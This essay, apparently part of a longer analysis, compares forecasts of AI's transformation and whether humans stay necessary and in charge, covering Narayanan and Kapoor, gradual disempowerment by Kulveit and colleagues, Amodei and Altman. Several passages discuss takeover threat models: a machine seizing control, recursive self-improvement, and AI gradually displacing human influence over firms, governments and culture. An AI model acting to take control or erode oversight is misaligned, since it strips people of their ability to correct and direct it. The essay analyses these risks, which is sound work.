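In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, so it could be both normal in their sense and transformative in Karnofsky's. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

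They separate the invention of a technology from its application and diffusion. With electricity, invention meant discovering the principles, application meant building appliances, and diffusion meant getting people and firms to use them. For AI, they divide diffusion into early adoption and the slower reorganisation of work and law.

Narayanan (2026) used factories as an example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. Owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, but that didn't work. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, which let owners lay out a factory around an assembly line. This change also required new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws.

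He expects AI to take decades for similar reasons. Prospect reports two of the pair's examples: hospital tools for predicting sepsis often fail in real use, and self-driving cars keep encountering unusual situations. Reliability is a large part of the problem. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

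An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same seven tasks in ten correctly every time, so a firm can safely give it those seven. Or it might fail at random on any task, so a job with five such steps would succeed only 17% of the time.

Narayanan thinks human work will move towards controlling AI, much as ships with engines need people to steer and navigate but not to row. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, test and maintain it, and take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, an engineer would get through 1.5 times as much work, but he expects the other two thirds to grow.

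Slow diffusion alone would not refute the Singularity hypothesis, since even twenty years of reorganisation after human-level AI would fit within a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor's account contradicts the hypothesis only if people continue to direct AI.

Their main reason is that learning and tools limit human performance more than biology does. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and hopes for "co-superintelligence". But people with AI can beat AI alone only while they have something to add. In chess, a top program now gains little or nothing from a human partner.

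Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, treat chess as an exception because raw calculation decides the game. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit depends on data and training, which people can also improve. Their answer is reasonable for elections, where much depends on chance, but less convincing for designing chips or proteins, where the best possible result may be far beyond anything people have achieved.

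Translation is probably the best evidence for their view. Narayanan says machines came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This is something like a test of D in one occupation, and so far people have passed it. But a decade is much less than a generation, and translators can still do parts of the job that the machines can't.

### How the normal-technology view has changed

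In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles to its power lie outside the system. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one. That condition is new, or at least much more prominent than it was in 2025.

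He still doubts that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence. An AI could make its successor faster and cheaper, because software can measure speed and cost. He thinks creativity would be harder to improve, because nobody knows how to test for it. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay highly and was persuaded that AI would affect jobs slowly, but he was much more worried about AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, pointing out that they had never used slow diffusion to argue that AI was safe from misuse. The argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

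The same would be true of a machine that tried to seize control. Slow diffusion may therefore protect people's jobs for decades without protecting their control at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that AI can be kept safe because people can control AI systems without first giving them the right values.

Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably right about the labour market of 2035, but argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is serious because electricity and engines never competed with people for the job of deciding what to do. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told historians in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". He may be right, but those systems still needed supervision.

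Narayanan and Kapoor also say their view is partly a prescription. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian whatever the AI's values, and wants laws and politics to prevent it. The next account is about whether people will refuse to hand over such decisions.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because institutions depend on people. In the United States, wages and salaries make up about 60% of national income, and household spending about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from firms that need their work.

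Suppose two firms compete, and one lets AI choose its suppliers and investments while the other has managers check every choice. Once the AI is good enough, checking only adds cost and delay, so the second firm must stop checking or lose customers. Firms can also copy a trained AI in minutes, whereas each new manager needs years of education. As more firms leave these decisions to AI, less income goes to workers, and what workers want has less effect on what firms produce.

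Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Automated police and soldiers might not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as human ones can. Elections could continue, but votes would decide less if politicians relied on AI for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws.

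Culture has similarly depended on people. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed most culture, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human believers. People might happily go along with this, since an AI companion can be more patient than most friends.

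Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

This account drops the sudden mechanism of Good and Yudkowsky and keeps the loss of human relevance, in the economy and in control.

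### Whether gradual is fast enough

Kulveit and colleagues don't say how long disempowerment would take, so their account may or may not be a version of the Singularity hypothesis. That depends on H as well as on the pace. Suppose people lose influence steadily from 2030 until they have none left in 2070. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, D is 40 years, which is too long. If it arrives in 2050, half of the decline happens before H, so D is 20 years and the hypothesis is true.

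The one dated forecast the paper cites is from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He put four fifths of this probability between 2030 and 2040. AGI did not yet exist when he wrote, so losing control by 2040 would mean a D of at most 16 years. "Gradual" describes how people lose control in his forecast, and the pace is close to Boris's.

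In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened organise, strike and vote. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that could come before machines are able to take over, caused by the belief that they soon will. In the same way, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money.

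History supports the objection and makes a smooth slide into irrelevance less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind countries that don't, unless they reach an international agreement. Conflict could also speed up the process, because a government facing unrest or war has more reason to automate its police and army.

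Owning capital might protect people even if working didn't. The paper cites an argument that it wouldn't be enough, because England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But British landowners kept a large share of political power until well into the nineteenth century. If owners of AI companies lost control that slowly, D would be several generations, at least for them.

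Kulveit and colleagues also suggest a remedy that would weaken their own argument if it worked. If people had AI delegates that understood complicated institutions and argued faithfully for their interests, they would have influence without supplying labour. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim this would be enough, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

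### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how well things could go with "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He expected it to then achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

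This is roughly a tenfold acceleration. Amodei didn't expect more, because experiments take time, data are scarce, and laws and habits change slowly. He and Narayanan therefore agree on many of the obstacles but not on their size. Amodei argued, for instance, that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have only small effects, so better drugs would need less testing.

He expected people to keep working at first. If AI did 90% of a job, people would do more of the remaining 10%, and their work would become more valuable. In the long run, he thought AI would become so capable and cheap that this would no longer hold. Society would then need a different way to distribute income, because human labour would probably lose its economic relevance. His optimism was about control, which he hoped democracies would keep by staying ahead in AI.

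Amodei's 2024 essay deliberately concentrated on the benefits of AI, but he has since become more worried about the transition. By May 2025 he was warning of sudden, widespread job losses among office workers, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider unlikely. His company has become more worried too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, still predicts enormous benefits for science and healthcare, but adds that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

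### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI systems with original insights in 2026 and robots able to do useful physical work in 2027. Researchers were already using AI to build better AI, which he saw as an early form of recursive self-improvement. He called the process gentle because each advance would soon seem ordinary, even as progress accelerated.

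A smooth curve can still produce a short D, as Kurzweil's does, so Altman's essay needs a separate argument that humans will stay relevant. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would find new ones because they care far more about other people than about machines. For example, a diner may want a human waiter, and a football crowd wants human players.

Such preferences could keep many people employed, but labour's share of income would stay high only if spending on services that customers wanted from a person grew as fast as the rest of the economy. If a fifth of all spending went on these services, labour would keep about a fifth of income, however capable the machines became. If spending on them stayed fixed while the economy grew a hundredfold, that share would fall to 0.2 per cent.

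On control, Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem (getting AI to act on what people really want) and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This is a goal, not a reason to expect success. In July 2026 he said the world was already in the singularity, which is a slightly stronger claim than saying the takeoff had begun, but he still expected a smooth curve.

### Do people remain necessary, and if not, do they remain in charge?

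Two questions separate these accounts better than their dates do:

| Account | Arrival | Speed and mechanism | Do people remain necessary? | If not, do they remain in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | at least a 10% chance by 2036 | any | left open | left open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | no date for human-level AI | decades of diffusion | yes, to steer AI | does not arise |
| Kulveit and colleagues | no date | gradual, through competition | no | no, unless societies intervene |
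| Amodei | possibly 2026 | about tenfold faster science | for a time | yes, if democracies lead |
| Altman | takeoff under way by 2025 | a smooth exponential, with AI helping to build AI | yes, where people prefer people | yes, if alignment succeeds and access is wide |

The two answers may not be independent. Kulveit and colleagues think people are in charge largely because they are necessary, so if they were no longer necessary, they would also lose control. Amodei's view depends on this being false, at least in the long run, because he expects people to govern an economy that no longer needs their work. Existing societies offer only partial evidence, since pensioners keep their votes and incomes without working but live in countries that still need most other adults to work.
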